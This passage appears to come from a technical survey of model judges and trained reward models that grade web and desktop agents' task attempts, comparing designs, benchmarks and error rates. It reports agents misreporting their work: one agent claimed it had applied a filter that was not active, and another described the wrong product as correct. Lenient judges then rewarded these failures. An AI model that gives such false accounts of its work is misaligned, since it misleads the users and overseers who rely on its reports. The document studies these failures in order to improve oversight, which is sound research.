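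A checker also has to lower the score enough when an essential fact is wrong. Some of Shi and colleagues' checkers detected the wrong number but barely lowered the score. If a checker averages 50 equally weighted items, a wrong total lowers the score by only 2%. A report with the wrong total and perfect formatting would then outscore one with the right total and two formatting mistakes, and GRPO would reinforce the wrong report. Shi and colleagues recommend hard gates, conditions that fail the whole piece of work if an essential fact is wrong, so that only work that passes them can earn partial credit.

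Testing a check with corrupted answers cannot show that it is too strict. Finding the problem with the IF formula takes a different correct answer, like the alternative solutions in *UI-Mate*. Both kinds of test depend on a person or model thinking of the right variation. The agent in the banking task overlooked the same thing when it wrote its check and when it tested it, which is a good reason to have the test cases written separately from the check.

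## What a model judge is shown, and how it reaches a verdict

A long attempt can produce more than a hundred screenshots, but a model judge can read only a limited amount at once (its context). The judge's designer therefore has to choose which screenshots and how much of the attempt's text to include.

### The last screenshot, the last few, or all of them

Pan and colleagues usually gave the judge only the actions and the last screenshot. This takes little compute and works when the result is visible at the end, but it fails when the important evidence appeared earlier, such as in an export dialog that showed the wrong folder.

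*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 human-labelled attempts on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. Its standard prompt contains the last five screenshots, with a red circle marking each click, and the full text of the agent's actions and reasoning. It also has rules for difficult cases. If the instruction asks a question, the agent has to state the answer and get it from the screen. A lucky guess counts as a failure, and so does a task permanently blocked by a login wall or network fault, even if the agent behaved sensibly. Detours don't matter if the agent gets to the right result.

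The judge from WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, receives the agent's final answer and all the screenshots, or by default the last 30 if there are too many. It receives no list of actions. According to *An Illusion of Progress?*, this many images overload the model, and false statements in the final answers often lead it to pass failed attempts. The paper also found that, for attempts by OpenAI's web agent Operator, the judge agreed with people much less often when the attempts were longer. The same was true of a judge that received only the last screenshot.

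### Choosing screenshots by relevance

*An Illusion of Progress?* proposes WebJudge, a judge that works in three steps. First, a model reads the task and lists its key requirements, such as the location and minimum rating in a restaurant search. It then describes each screenshot, scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5, and keeps those that reach a threshold. Finally, it gives a verdict based on the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the agent's actions. On Operator's attempts, WebJudge's agreement with people stayed relatively high even when the attempts were 80 steps long.

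WebJudge calls a model for every screenshot, so long attempts are expensive to judge. If a small model is trained to score the screenshots, the larger model needs only two calls per attempt.

### The Universal Verifier, step by step

WebJudge scores each screenshot against the task as a whole. The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built for web tasks, scores it against each requirement separately. One of their examples asks the agent to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The verifier goes through ten steps:

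1. **Write a rubric.** From the instruction alone, a model writes a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. Here they are to identify the product, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as possible without the user's permission. The model also does a first round of scoring using only the text of the attempt.
2. **Score relevance.** A model rates every screenshot against every criterion. One screenshot from the product research scored 10 for the first criterion and 0 for the other two. The last screenshot scored 0, 6 and 10.
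3. **Select screenshots.** The verifier keeps the most relevant few for each criterion. If two tie, it prefers the later one, which is more likely to show the current state.
4. **Extract evidence.** A model examines the selected screenshots and writes down what they show about each criterion.
5. **Settle conditions.** Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances, for example "if organic blueberries are unavailable, buy non-organic ones". The verifier now decides which ones count.
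6. **Check assumptions.** It compares what the rubric took for granted with what the screenshots show.
7. **Score again.** It rescores the criteria using the screenshots, which override anything the agent claimed. In the example, the agent lost a point for copying the name "Cardon" as "Caron".
8. **Look for side effects,** such as an item in the cart that the user didn't ask for.
9. **Decide the outcome,** success or failure.
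10. **Diagnose the errors,** with the type of each error and the step where it happened.

For an attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier made 65 model calls, 47 of them to score relevance. To reduce random variation, it can run steps 7 to 9 several times and take the median rubric score and the majority verdict.

#### Why the rubric comes first

In early versions, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the attempt. With the attempt in its input, the model tended to write criteria that the agent could meet, or that described what the agent had done instead of what the user had asked for. Writing the rubric before the model receives the attempt removes this bias.

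A rubric written from the instruction can still contain requirements that the instruction doesn't include. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent got 5 of 9 points and failed. Under an improved rubric without those requirements, it got 5 of 6 and passed.

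Rosset and colleagues also try to avoid penalizing the same mistake twice. An agent had to find the net worth of the member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys with the longest surname. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not on the next criterion, because it did look up Timberlake's net worth.

#### Why process and outcome get separate scores

The rubric produces a process score, which measures how well the agent carried out the task:

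process score = points earned / points available, counting only the criteria that apply

For example, one task was to find the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, or to state that no such flight existed. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for checking the flights and 1 of 4 for reporting the price, for a score of 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no such flight, the price criterion would have been left out of both the points earned and the points possible.

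The outcome is a separate yes or no, based on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Such a user might accept $5.95 rounded to $6, but not a warranty they didn't request.

The two scores differ when something outside the agent's control gets in the way. Suppose the agent finds the right product but a login wall stops it from adding the product to the cart. If it reports the problem clearly, it gets full marks for process, but the outcome is a failure because the user still doesn't have the product. A single score would have to either reward an attempt that achieved nothing for the user or, as Sun and colleagues' prompt does, penalize the agent for something it couldn't control.

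### A text timeline with images on request

Wan and colleagues divide judging into finding the screenshot that contains the decisive evidence and reading the relevant detail from it. Their judge, SeekJudge, uses one small model in four roles:

- **Condense** compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes a few lines about what changed.
- **Ground** takes the screenshot before the action and the raw command, such as a click at position 128, 453, and identifies the button or field at that position.
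- **Seek** reads the resulting text timeline. If it needs more evidence, it picks a screenshot and asks a specific question about it. It can do this for up to eight rounds.
- **Analyze** answers the question using only that screenshot.

In the PDF example, the timeline might record that the agent pressed Export, and Seek could then check which folder the dialog showed. Seek finally gives the attempt seven scores, including how much of the task the agent completed and how reliable the evidence for and against success is. A small statistical model combines these into one number, and a threshold turns that number into a verdict. Seek also classifies every step, for example as a milestone or a wrong action.

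No role receives more than two images at once, which keeps the context small. For an attempt with 52 screenshots, SeekJudge's largest request is about 12,000 tokens, compared with about 80,000 for CUAJudge, an existing judge that reads many screenshots together. Condense and Ground can also run while the agent is still attempting the task. In training, this reduced the average overhead, mostly time spent waiting for verdicts, from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction.

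Wan and colleagues tested the parts of this design on 278 human-labelled attempts, using stronger models in the four roles. They measured F1, 2PR/(P + R), which combines precision (P) and recall (R) and is high only when both are high. With the timeline alone, F1 was 72.6. Adding Seek's questions raised it to 74.9, a small gain for a sample of this size. Removing Condense's descriptions from the timeline, without adding questions, lowered it from 72.6 to 67.1. The descriptions of screen changes therefore contributed more to the verdicts than the ability to go back to the images.

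### What happens when the evidence changes

The designs differ in both the images and the text they use:

| Judge | Screenshots | Text from the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Usually the last one | Actions |
| Sun and colleagues' standard prompt | Last five | Actions and reasoning |
| WebVoyager | All, or the last 30 | Final answer |
| WebJudge | Those most relevant to the task | Actions |
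| Universal Verifier | Those most relevant to each criterion | Actions and final answer |
| SeekJudge | Single images on request | Timeline written from the screenshots and actions |

Sun and colleagues tested how much each kind of evidence matters by changing one part of their standard prompt at a time.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Last three screenshots, or the first and last two | Less than half a point | 5–7% |
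| No red circles on clicks | No loss | 5–7% |
| No reasoning, but actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No reasoning or actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |

Varying the number of final screenshots from one to 16 changed each judge's accuracy by two or three points, with no consistent trend.

Removing all the text did far more damage, especially on websites, where the last few screenshots may not show what the agent typed earlier. The 7.2-point fall is a net change. If 22.7% of verdicts changed in total, about 15% went from right to wrong and almost 8% from wrong to right.

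Changing the screenshots flipped verdicts in both directions about equally, so accuracy barely changed. It flipped no more verdicts than repeating the same prompt with some randomness in the model's output, which flipped 6–9%. Even this much instability matters in training, because if each verdict has an independent 6% chance of flipping, a group of eight attempts has a 39% chance of at least one flip.

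*AgentRewardBench* compared screenshots with accessibility trees, which are text outlines of a page's buttons, links and other elements. The judge, GPT-4o mini, received only the final state of the page in either form.

| Final state of the page | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither form | 60.7% | 73.9% | 66.7 |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 70.8 |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7 |
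| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 70.6 |

With neither the screenshot nor the tree, the judge's F1 was only four or five points lower, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that the judge bases much of its verdict on the text. The judge recognized more successes with the tree and wrongly passed fewer failures with the screenshot. Using both was no better than using one. These results come from one small model from 2024, and the differences between the last three rows are modest.

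Wan and colleagues tested more directly whether extra images distract a judge. They took 123 attempts in which one screenshot was enough to decide the verdict, and always showed the judge that screenshot while adding others from the same attempt. The judge was CUAJudge, running on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. As the number of images grew, it passed more attempts, including more failed ones. Recall rose slightly, but precision fell from 56% to 45% and F1 from 68 to 61.

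For comparison, they added noise images that took up the same number of tokens. F1 held steady up to eight images and then rose. The judge therefore got worse because the other screenshots showed plausible but less relevant moments from the attempt, not because the prompt was longer.

### Do the screenshots matter or not?

Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of screenshots hardly matters, yet WebJudge, the Universal Verifier and SeekJudge all select them carefully. The experiments tested different things, so they conflict less than they appear to.

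Sun and colleagues chose screenshots by position rather than relevance, so the last three, five and 16 screenshots would all miss a decisive event at step 12 of 60. Their judges also had the full text of the attempt, which can make up for a missing image. They reported average accuracy, in which a rise in false positives can cancel out a fall in false negatives.

Wan and colleagues, by contrast, always included the decisive screenshot and measured the harm from adding others. They tested only one small judge, and a stronger model might be less easily distracted.

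Judges are probably also less accurate on longer attempts. When Sun and colleagues compared judges with OSWorld's scripts, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% on attempts longer than 16 steps, and the false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. They attribute this to showing judges only the last five screenshots, which can't confirm that the agent completed a long task. Long tasks may also be harder to judge for other reasons, and some of the scripts' verdicts are wrong.

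Comparisons with more elaborate judges don't settle how much the screenshots matter either. When Rosset and colleagues ran WebVoyager's judge on the same underlying model as their Universal Verifier, its kappa against human labels rose from 0.31 to 0.43, still well below the Universal Verifier's 0.64. The remaining gap shows that design matters, but the two judges differ in their rubrics, text and scoring as well as their screenshots.

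The last five screenshots are probably enough to judge a short attempt if the judge also sees a full record of actions. For long attempts, there is a good case for choosing screenshots by relevance instead, but none of these studies compares the two methods while keeping everything else the same.

### When the agent's account is false

The text that helps judges most also contains the agent's own claims about its actions, some of which are false. In one *AgentRewardBench* case, the agent had to filter a list by ID. After several failed tries, it wrote that it had succeeded, although no filter was active. The judge repeated the claim in its explanation and judged the task successful.

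In another case, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but described it as the right one. A judge without the screenshots could not detect the mistake. Even with screenshots, a false claim can pass if the images are merely consistent with it, as with the PDF saved to the wrong folder.

Sun and colleagues think this explains why the judges they tested so often accepted unfinished work. They had warned the judges in the prompt that the record might falsely claim success, but passing an incomplete task was still every judge's most common error. The explanation is plausible, but their experiment doesn't prove it. Removing the text lowered accuracy, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the judges became less lenient.

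Leaving out the agent's reasoning while keeping its actions would remove many of the claims but lower accuracy by 1.8 points. WebJudge leaves out the final answer as well, so it can't detect whether the answer is wrong or missing. An annotator working with Rosset and colleagues described an agent that found the right list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. The annotator thought the attempt was close to correct until the Universal Verifier flagged the omission.

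The Universal Verifier keeps the final answer and checks it against the screenshots. It scores the rubric once from the text alone and again with the images, because a model that has the images from the start may use them to fill in support for a claim the agent made without basis. A difference between the two scores marks a claim for closer inspection. The verifier penalizes claims that the screenshots contradict, claims with no evidence behind them, and conclusions the agent reached without looking at everything it needed to. In one attempt, it caught the agent reporting that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, when the page the agent had read gave the figure as 2.8%.

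## How often model judges agree with people

Researchers test how often a judge is right by having people label recorded attempts and then running the judge on the same recordings. *AgentRewardBench* did this for web agents in 2025. None of its 12 judges reached 70% precision, which means that at least three in ten of the attempts each judge passed had failed.

### Web agents in 2025

These are some of the results on its 1,302 attempts, with the scripts' figures for comparison:

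| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with the final page as a text outline | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Pan and colleagues' design, run on GPT-4o | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with the final page as a text outline | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, which rates a summary of page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| The benchmarks' scripts | 83.8% | 55.9% |

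A judge that passes this many failures inflates an agent's score. The GPT-4o judge marked 52.6% of the Qwen2.5-VL agent's WebArena tasks as successful, while the experts marked only 33.3%.

In one case, the user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In another, the agent had to find a driving time. It got the time onto the screen but then reported that the task was impossible, and the judge still passed the attempt.

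*An Illusion of Progress?* soon showed that a judge could exceed 70%. On the same benchmark, its WebJudge reached a precision of 73.7% with GPT-4o and 82.0% with OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The o4-mini version was too strict, though. On WorkArena++, it passed only 3.5% of the GPT-4o agent's attempts, while the experts passed 18.4%.

The same paper tested judges on six agents' attempts at 300 tasks on live websites. At least two people labelled each attempt, and a third settled disagreements. With o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with the human labels on 85.7% of attempts, compared with 79.5% for Pan and colleagues' design and 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge.

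### Desktop attempts

*CUARewardBench* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, tests judges on 272 recorded OSWorld attempts by seven agents. Annotators labelled 139 as successes and 133 as failures. They counted an attempt as a failure if it left behind harm that someone would have to undo. The benchmark excludes attempts of 25 steps or more and tasks that no agent or nearly every agent completed.

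GLM-4.5V, which has 106 billion parameters, was the best of the seven open models tested as judges. When the prompt asked only whether the attempt had succeeded, the model passed 93% of the successes and 29% of the failures. When the prompt also asked for redundant steps, the first mistake and a better action, the model passed 77% of the successes and 17% of the failures. Accuracy hardly changed (82.0% with the first prompt and 80.1% with the second), so the more demanding prompt mostly replaced false positives with false negatives.

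The team examined 53 of GLM-4.5V's errors with the demanding prompt. In 19, the judge had the right facts but reasoned badly from them. In 16, it misread the screen. For example, it didn't notice that an agent told to strike through a line of text had missed the last few characters. Only one error came from hidden state. An agent had compressed an image to under 600 KB, but no screenshot showed the file size. The true number of hidden-state errors may be higher, because the annotators worked from stored recordings and could have missed hidden failures themselves.

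Judges did worse on individual steps. On 346 steps that people labelled as helpful or harmful, GLM-4.5V was right about 68% of the time. The team picked harmful steps that looked reasonable and helpful steps that were not obvious.

### A better design or a better model

Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench to compare their Universal Verifier with earlier judges. All the attempts in it come from Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. Microsoft experts labelled 140 of them, and annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled another 106, with at least two people on each. The table gives the result on Microsoft's set first, then on Browserbase's.

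| Judge | Underlying model | False positive rate | False negative rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

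With the newer model, both older judges passed far fewer failures but also rejected more successes, and WebJudge's kappa fell on Microsoft's set. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design.

The design seems to explain only part of the result. In another experiment, GPT-4o both wrote and scored the rubrics, and the Universal Verifier still marked 36% of the failures in Microsoft's set as successes. Its kappa was 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge on the same model. The design raised kappa by about 0.2 with either model, but most of the fall in false positives came from replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2.

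The 8% from Browserbase's set is a better guide to new attempts than the 1% from Microsoft's set, which Rosset and colleagues used to refine the verifier over 32 experiments. The published rates also imply that Microsoft's set contains only about 60 failures, so 1% is less than one wrong pass per run.

### When most attempts fail

The difference between 1% and 8% matters most when an agent rarely succeeds. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, a judge's precision is

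precision = s(1 − FNR) / [s(1 − FNR) + (1 − s)FPR]

where FNR and FPR are its false negative and false positive rates. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and 100 succeed.

| Judge | Successes passed | Failures passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o (FPR 45%, FNR 24%) | 76 of 100 | 405 of 900 | 16% |
| Universal Verifier, rates from Microsoft's set (1%, 32%) | 68 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 88% |
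| Universal Verifier, rates from Browserbase's set (8%, 31%) | 69 of 100 | 72 of 900 | 49% |

With WebVoyager's judge, five of every six rewarded attempts would be failures. With the Universal Verifier, about one in eight or about half would be failures, depending on which set better represents the new attempts. If half the attempts succeeded, precision would be 63% for WebVoyager's judge and 99% or 90% for the Universal Verifier.

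The calculation assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same as the agent changes, which may not be true. Still, Browserbase's set shows the same effect: only about one attempt in six succeeded, and the published figures imply a precision of a little over 60% for the Universal Verifier. A judge's passes are therefore least reliable on tasks that the agent can barely do, where each success also carries the most weight in GRPO.

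### The best judges in 2026

The 27-judge test by Sun and colleagues is the broadest of these. Three people independently labelled each of its 1,019 attempts. When they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the attempt together and decided the label. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures.

The researchers selected a hard subset of 284 attempts, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. About 70% of these attempts are failures, and many of the failures look like completed tasks.

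| Judge | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy, hard subset | False positive rate, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11% | 9% | 69.7% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12% | 8% | 67.3% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 20% | 3% | 59.2% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 8% | 27% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31% | 3% | 39.4% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 54% | 0.2% | 31.1% | 99% |

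A judge that always answered "fail" would also score 69.7% on the hard subset. Claude Opus 4.8 is more useful, since it recognised about 70% of both the successes and the failures. But its kappa, calculated from the published rates, falls from about 0.79 on the full set to about 0.35 on the hard subset.

The hard subset isn't typical of the attempts a judge grades. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 105 errors in total, about 86 of them on the 284 attempts in that subset. It was right about 97% of the time on the other 735. The best judges are therefore reliable on attempts that people find clear, but much less reliable on those that people argue about.

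Within the hard subset, judges were least accurate on Windows and most accurate on phones. They caught planning failures, which often show up in the agent's written reasoning, more often than failures visible only on the screen.

Claude Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, and later models may do better. Among OpenAI's models, accuracy on the hard subset rose from 39.4% for GPT-4o to 58.1% for GPT-5 and 67.3% for GPT-5.5. GPT-4o already scored 81.0% on the full set, so there was less room to improve there.

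### Leniency

Most of the 27 judges were lenient. By their published rates, they passed 23% of failures and rejected 7% of successes on average. Sun and colleagues report about three false positives for every false negative, and about two for the strongest judges. The published rates for all 27 imply a higher ratio, about 4.5 to one, partly because the set contains more failures than successes.

The most common error was passing an unfinished task, which accounted for about two-thirds of all mistakes. Sun and colleagues report that it made up at least 48% of each judge's mistakes, but that can't be right for GPT-5.2, whose published rates imply about 45 false positives (unfinished tasks passed) and 119 false negatives (finished tasks failed). Claude Haiku 4.5 also tended to be strict. Judges are often too lenient, but their designers can avoid much of this by choosing a different model.

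GPT-5.2's strictness also helps explain the Universal Verifier's results. In Sun and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 with a simple prompt and no rubric passed 8% of failures and rejected 27% of successes. The Universal Verifier's rates on Browserbase's set were similar, at 8% and 31%, although the two tests used different attempts.

Sun and colleagues suggest that explicitly telling the judge to verify completion might reduce leniency, but did not test this. The results with GLM-4.5V suggest that a stricter prompt would catch more unfinished attempts but reject more finished ones.

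### More thinking, repeated runs and voting

Longer reasoning helped weak judges more than strong ones. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, but by only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest setting tested.

Repeated runs, which flip 6–9% of a judge's verdicts, left its overall accuracy about the same, so they only replaced some errors with others.

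Voting would work well if judges made independent mistakes. Three judges that were each right 89.6% of the time would then produce a correct majority verdict in 97% of cases:

0.896³ + 3 × 0.896² × 0.104 ≈ 0.97

In Sun and colleagues' test, a majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about a point, at several times the cost, because the judges were failing on the same attempts. Mixing models from different companies would not help much, since judges from different families agreed almost as closely (average kappa 0.709) as judges from the same family (0.731).

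For 99% of the attempts, at least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict. Sun and colleagues take this to suggest that combining the verdicts better could help. This is weak evidence, because a pool of two judges, one that passes every attempt and one that fails every attempt, would reach 100%.

*CUARewardBench* makes voting more precise by letting the panel abstain. The panel runs GLM-4.5V once with each prompt and Qwen2.5-VL-32B once with the demanding one, and gives a verdict only when all three results agree. Its precision was 89.8%, compared with 81.6% for a majority vote of the same three. The published rates imply that the panel abstained on 94 of the 272 attempts, or 35%, and was right on about 92% of the rest.

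In training, a developer could discard the attempts without a verdict and collect more. The Youtu-Agent Team has not tried this in reinforcement learning and warns that the discarded attempts might be the most valuable. If judges disagree mainly on difficult attempts, the agent would get fewer rewards on the tasks where it has the most to learn.

### How far people agree with one another

Pairs of Sun and colleagues' three annotators agreed on 83.3% of attempts on average, and all three agreed on 75%. If the annotators' errors were independent, each would have been right about 91% of the time, roughly as often as the best judge. Their real accuracy could be lower, because the same misleading recording can fool more than one person.

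The reviewers discarded 109 of the 1,128 labelled attempts because of remaining quality problems. While checking candidates for the hard subset, they found 18 attempts with the wrong label. These checks make the benchmark more reliable, but also cleaner than the data in a training run, where a judge has to score unclear attempts too.

Browserbase's annotators first judged each attempt on their own, then read the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons and could change their judgments. They changed 34 of their success-or-failure judgments (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure.

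Many of these changes look like real corrections. One annotator had passed an agent that was looking for the cheapest used Porsche 911 meeting several conditions, because the agent had set all the right filters. The verifier flagged a cheaper car visible in the same results.

However, the annotators read only the Universal Verifier's reasons, and the Browserbase results in the earlier table use the changed labels for all three judges, which favours the Universal Verifier. Against the original labels, it had a false negative rate of 62% and a kappa of 0.39, while the annotators' kappa with one another was 0.57. Rosset and colleagues say their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but for success or failure, that is true only after the annotators had read its reasons.

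People agreed less about how well the agent had carried out a task, with a kappa between 0.36 and 0.45. The Universal Verifier's process scores matched the annotators' original ones about as well, with a kappa of 0.43.

*AgentRewardBench*'s labels may be too generous. Rosset and colleagues had an expert review 30 random attempts that the benchmark counted as successes and the agent had ended itself. The expert rejected 8 of them. In one rejected attempt, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose a mattress listing with a phone screenshot.

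With a sample of 30, the true share of disputed successes could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. A single reviewer, from a team with a strict definition of success, made the decisions. The review covered only attempts the benchmark had passed, so it couldn't find good attempts that the benchmark had failed. If the reviewer was right, the judges' precision on that benchmark was even lower than the published figures.

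### Agreement with existing checkers

Sun and colleagues also compared judges with the checkers of three existing benchmarks. The best judges agreed with AndroidWorld's checkers on close to 90% of attempts, with WebArena's on about 84%, and with the desktop benchmark's on roughly three quarters. Every judge agreed with the checkers most often on phones and least often on the desktop.

In 88% of the disagreements on OSWorld, the judge passed an attempt that the script failed. Either a lenient judge or faulty scripts could explain this pattern. *VeriCUA* had attributed about 18 of 28 such cases to faulty scripts.

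The human labels in *CUARewardBench* also suggest that the scripts cause some of the gap. GLM-4.5V, an older open model, agreed with people on 80–82% of OSWorld attempts, more often than much stronger judges agreed with the scripts. But those attempts were shorter and excluded the hardest tasks, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the scripts.

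## Reward models trained for the job against general models that are prompted

In Sun and colleagues' test of 27 judges, the most accurate were expensive commercial models, and small open models marked a large share of the failed attempts as successful. A developer who can't afford the best judges can train a small model on attempts already labeled as successes or failures. This produces an outcome reward model, which is trained specifically to judge whether a whole trajectory succeeded.

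Training changes the model's weights, while a prompt changes only its input. Training can correct a strong tendency to pass every attempt, and it can prepare a model for unfamiliar input such as dozens of large screenshots. But it requires many labelled attempts, and the model also learns the mistakes in the labels.

### Where the labels come from

Human labels are the most trustworthy, but they take a long time to produce. Sun and colleagues spent about 800 hours labelling and reviewing their benchmark of 1,019 attempts, or roughly 47 minutes per attempt. At that rate, the 70,000 attempts they later used for training would have taken one person more than 25 years of full-time work. Developers therefore get most of their labels from checkers, other models, or both.

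Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAgent*, trained a reward model on judgments from a prompted general model. They collected attempts at 43 Chrome tasks from OSWorld and asked GPT-4o to judge each one and explain its reasoning. They kept the 860 judgments that matched the verdict of OSWorld's checker. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on these and on 1,000 descriptions of how the screen changed after an action.

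The untrained model's precision on AgentRewardBench fell from 64.1% with only the last screenshot to 25.4% with all of them. After training, its precision with all the screenshots was 71.6%, close to GPT-4o's 72.1%. It also reached 69.3% on OSWorld's office and professional programs, compared with 70.4% for GPT-4o, although its training examples came only from Chrome.

Filtering GPT-4o's judgments with the checker removes many of GPT-4o's errors but not the checker's. If GPT-4o correctly accepted the renamed PDF and the script rejected it, the filter would discard the example. The judge would then be trained on few examples of valid work that scripts reject.

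### Other early reward models

*WebRL* (2024) trained web agents with an outcome reward model and generated new tasks from the agent's failed attempts. The success rate of a Llama 3.1 8B agent on WebArena-Lite rose from 4.8% to 42.4%. This result reflects the whole training method, so it doesn't measure the reward model's accuracy.

WebJudge-7B uses a small model for part of WebJudge's work and o4-mini for the final verdict. Wan and colleagues quote a precision of 75.7% and a recall of 58.0% for this combination on AgentRewardBench. With o4-mini alone, precision was 82.0% and recall was 47.8%. The cheaper combination therefore passed more of the successful runs, but a larger share of the runs it passed had actually failed.

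ByteDance used its agent, UI-TARS-2, to judge its own attempts at web tasks that had no checker or reference answer. The model received the full text of an attempt and the last five screenshots, and its score was the reward (*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, 2025). ByteDance had first improved the model's judging with annotated examples and a separate round of reinforcement learning.

On 300 human-labelled attempts, UI-TARS-2 reached an F1 of 83.8 as a judge, with what the report calls a relatively high false positive rate. The F1 is hard to interpret without the share of attempts that succeeded. If 72% had succeeded, a judge that passed every attempt would have scored about the same. Using the same model as agent and judge is also risky, because the judge may misread the same parts of the screen as the agent.

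### OS-Shepherd: labels from agreement

After their study of 27 judges, Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd, a pair of open reward models with 9 and 35 billion parameters. They did not label the training data by majority vote, which had barely improved on the best single judge. The makers of a training set, unlike those of a benchmark, can leave out any attempt they are unsure about.

They collected attempts by agents from five model families and added existing public collections. Several strong judges then scored the attempts using different numbers of screenshots, which produced 321,631 verdicts. An attempt stayed in the set only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges disagreed with the majority. About 85% of the attempts passed this filter.

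The resulting set has about 96,600 samples from 70,000 attempts, since an attempt can appear twice, once with only a verdict and once with a verdict plus ratings for efficiency and side effects. Each sample includes a judge's written reasoning. This usually comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, because mixing the styles of many judges had made early training unstable.

In the first of two training stages, the model learned to reproduce the reasoning and verdicts. This corrected most of its leniency, but it still passed many false successes, which are failed attempts whose records look like completed tasks.

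The second stage used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 attempts, most of them false successes. The researchers chose attempts that the model misjudged when it always picked its most likely output, but sometimes judged correctly when its output was partly random. These attempts suit GRPO because the verdicts within a group differ. The model produced eight verdicts for each attempt. A verdict earned 1 if it matched the label, 0.1 if it was wrong but in the right format, and 0 if it was in the wrong format.

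| Model | Accuracy | Failures caught | Successes recognised | Accuracy, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 76.7% | 59.9% | 98.9% | 39.4% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | 82.2% | 74.5% | 92.4% | 51.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 86.2% | 85.0% | 62.7% |

The benchmark has 579 failures and 440 successes. The 9B model's wrong passes fell from about 232 to 81, while its wrong rejections rose from about 5 to 59. The first stage produced most of the gain in accuracy. The second mainly made the model stricter, so it caught more failures but also rejected more successes.

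The 35B version is only 2.5 points more accurate than the 9B on the hard subset and slightly less accurate on the full set. Before training, it was 5.5 points ahead on the full set. The two may be close now because they learned from the same labels, although the experiment doesn't test this.

Requiring judges to agree doesn't remove errors they all make. If an agent's false claim misleads every judge in the panel, the attempt enters the training set as a success. The filter also discards attempts on which strong judges disagree, so the model trains on few of the cases where a better judge would be most useful.

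The trained models, like general ones, are weak at rating side effects. General judges tend to give successful attempts the top rating regardless of what the agent did. OS-Shepherd-9B scored 44.1 on this measure and the 35B model scored 47.7, both below the 50 that a judge would score by always giving the same rating. Part of the shortfall comes from successes that the models wrongly rejected, which also lower this score.

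### SeekJudge-9B: learning from a larger system

SeekJudge turns an attempt into a text timeline and then queries single screenshots. Wan and colleagues trained one 9-billion-parameter model to fill all four roles in this system. They used distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the output of larger ones.

They first wrote the instructions for the larger models. A coding agent revised the definition of success until the results matched about 20 attempts that a person had scored in detail. The agent also revised the instructions for asking questions by comparing the results with descriptions that OpenAI's Codex had written of about 1,000 attempts.

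DeepSeek-V3.2 then filled the questioning and scoring role, while Gemini 3.0 Flash filled the other three. The researchers ran this system on attempts at 10,905 tasks and recorded every role's inputs and outputs as training samples. Training Qwen3.5-9B on 45,416 of these samples took about 41 hours on eight workstation graphics cards.

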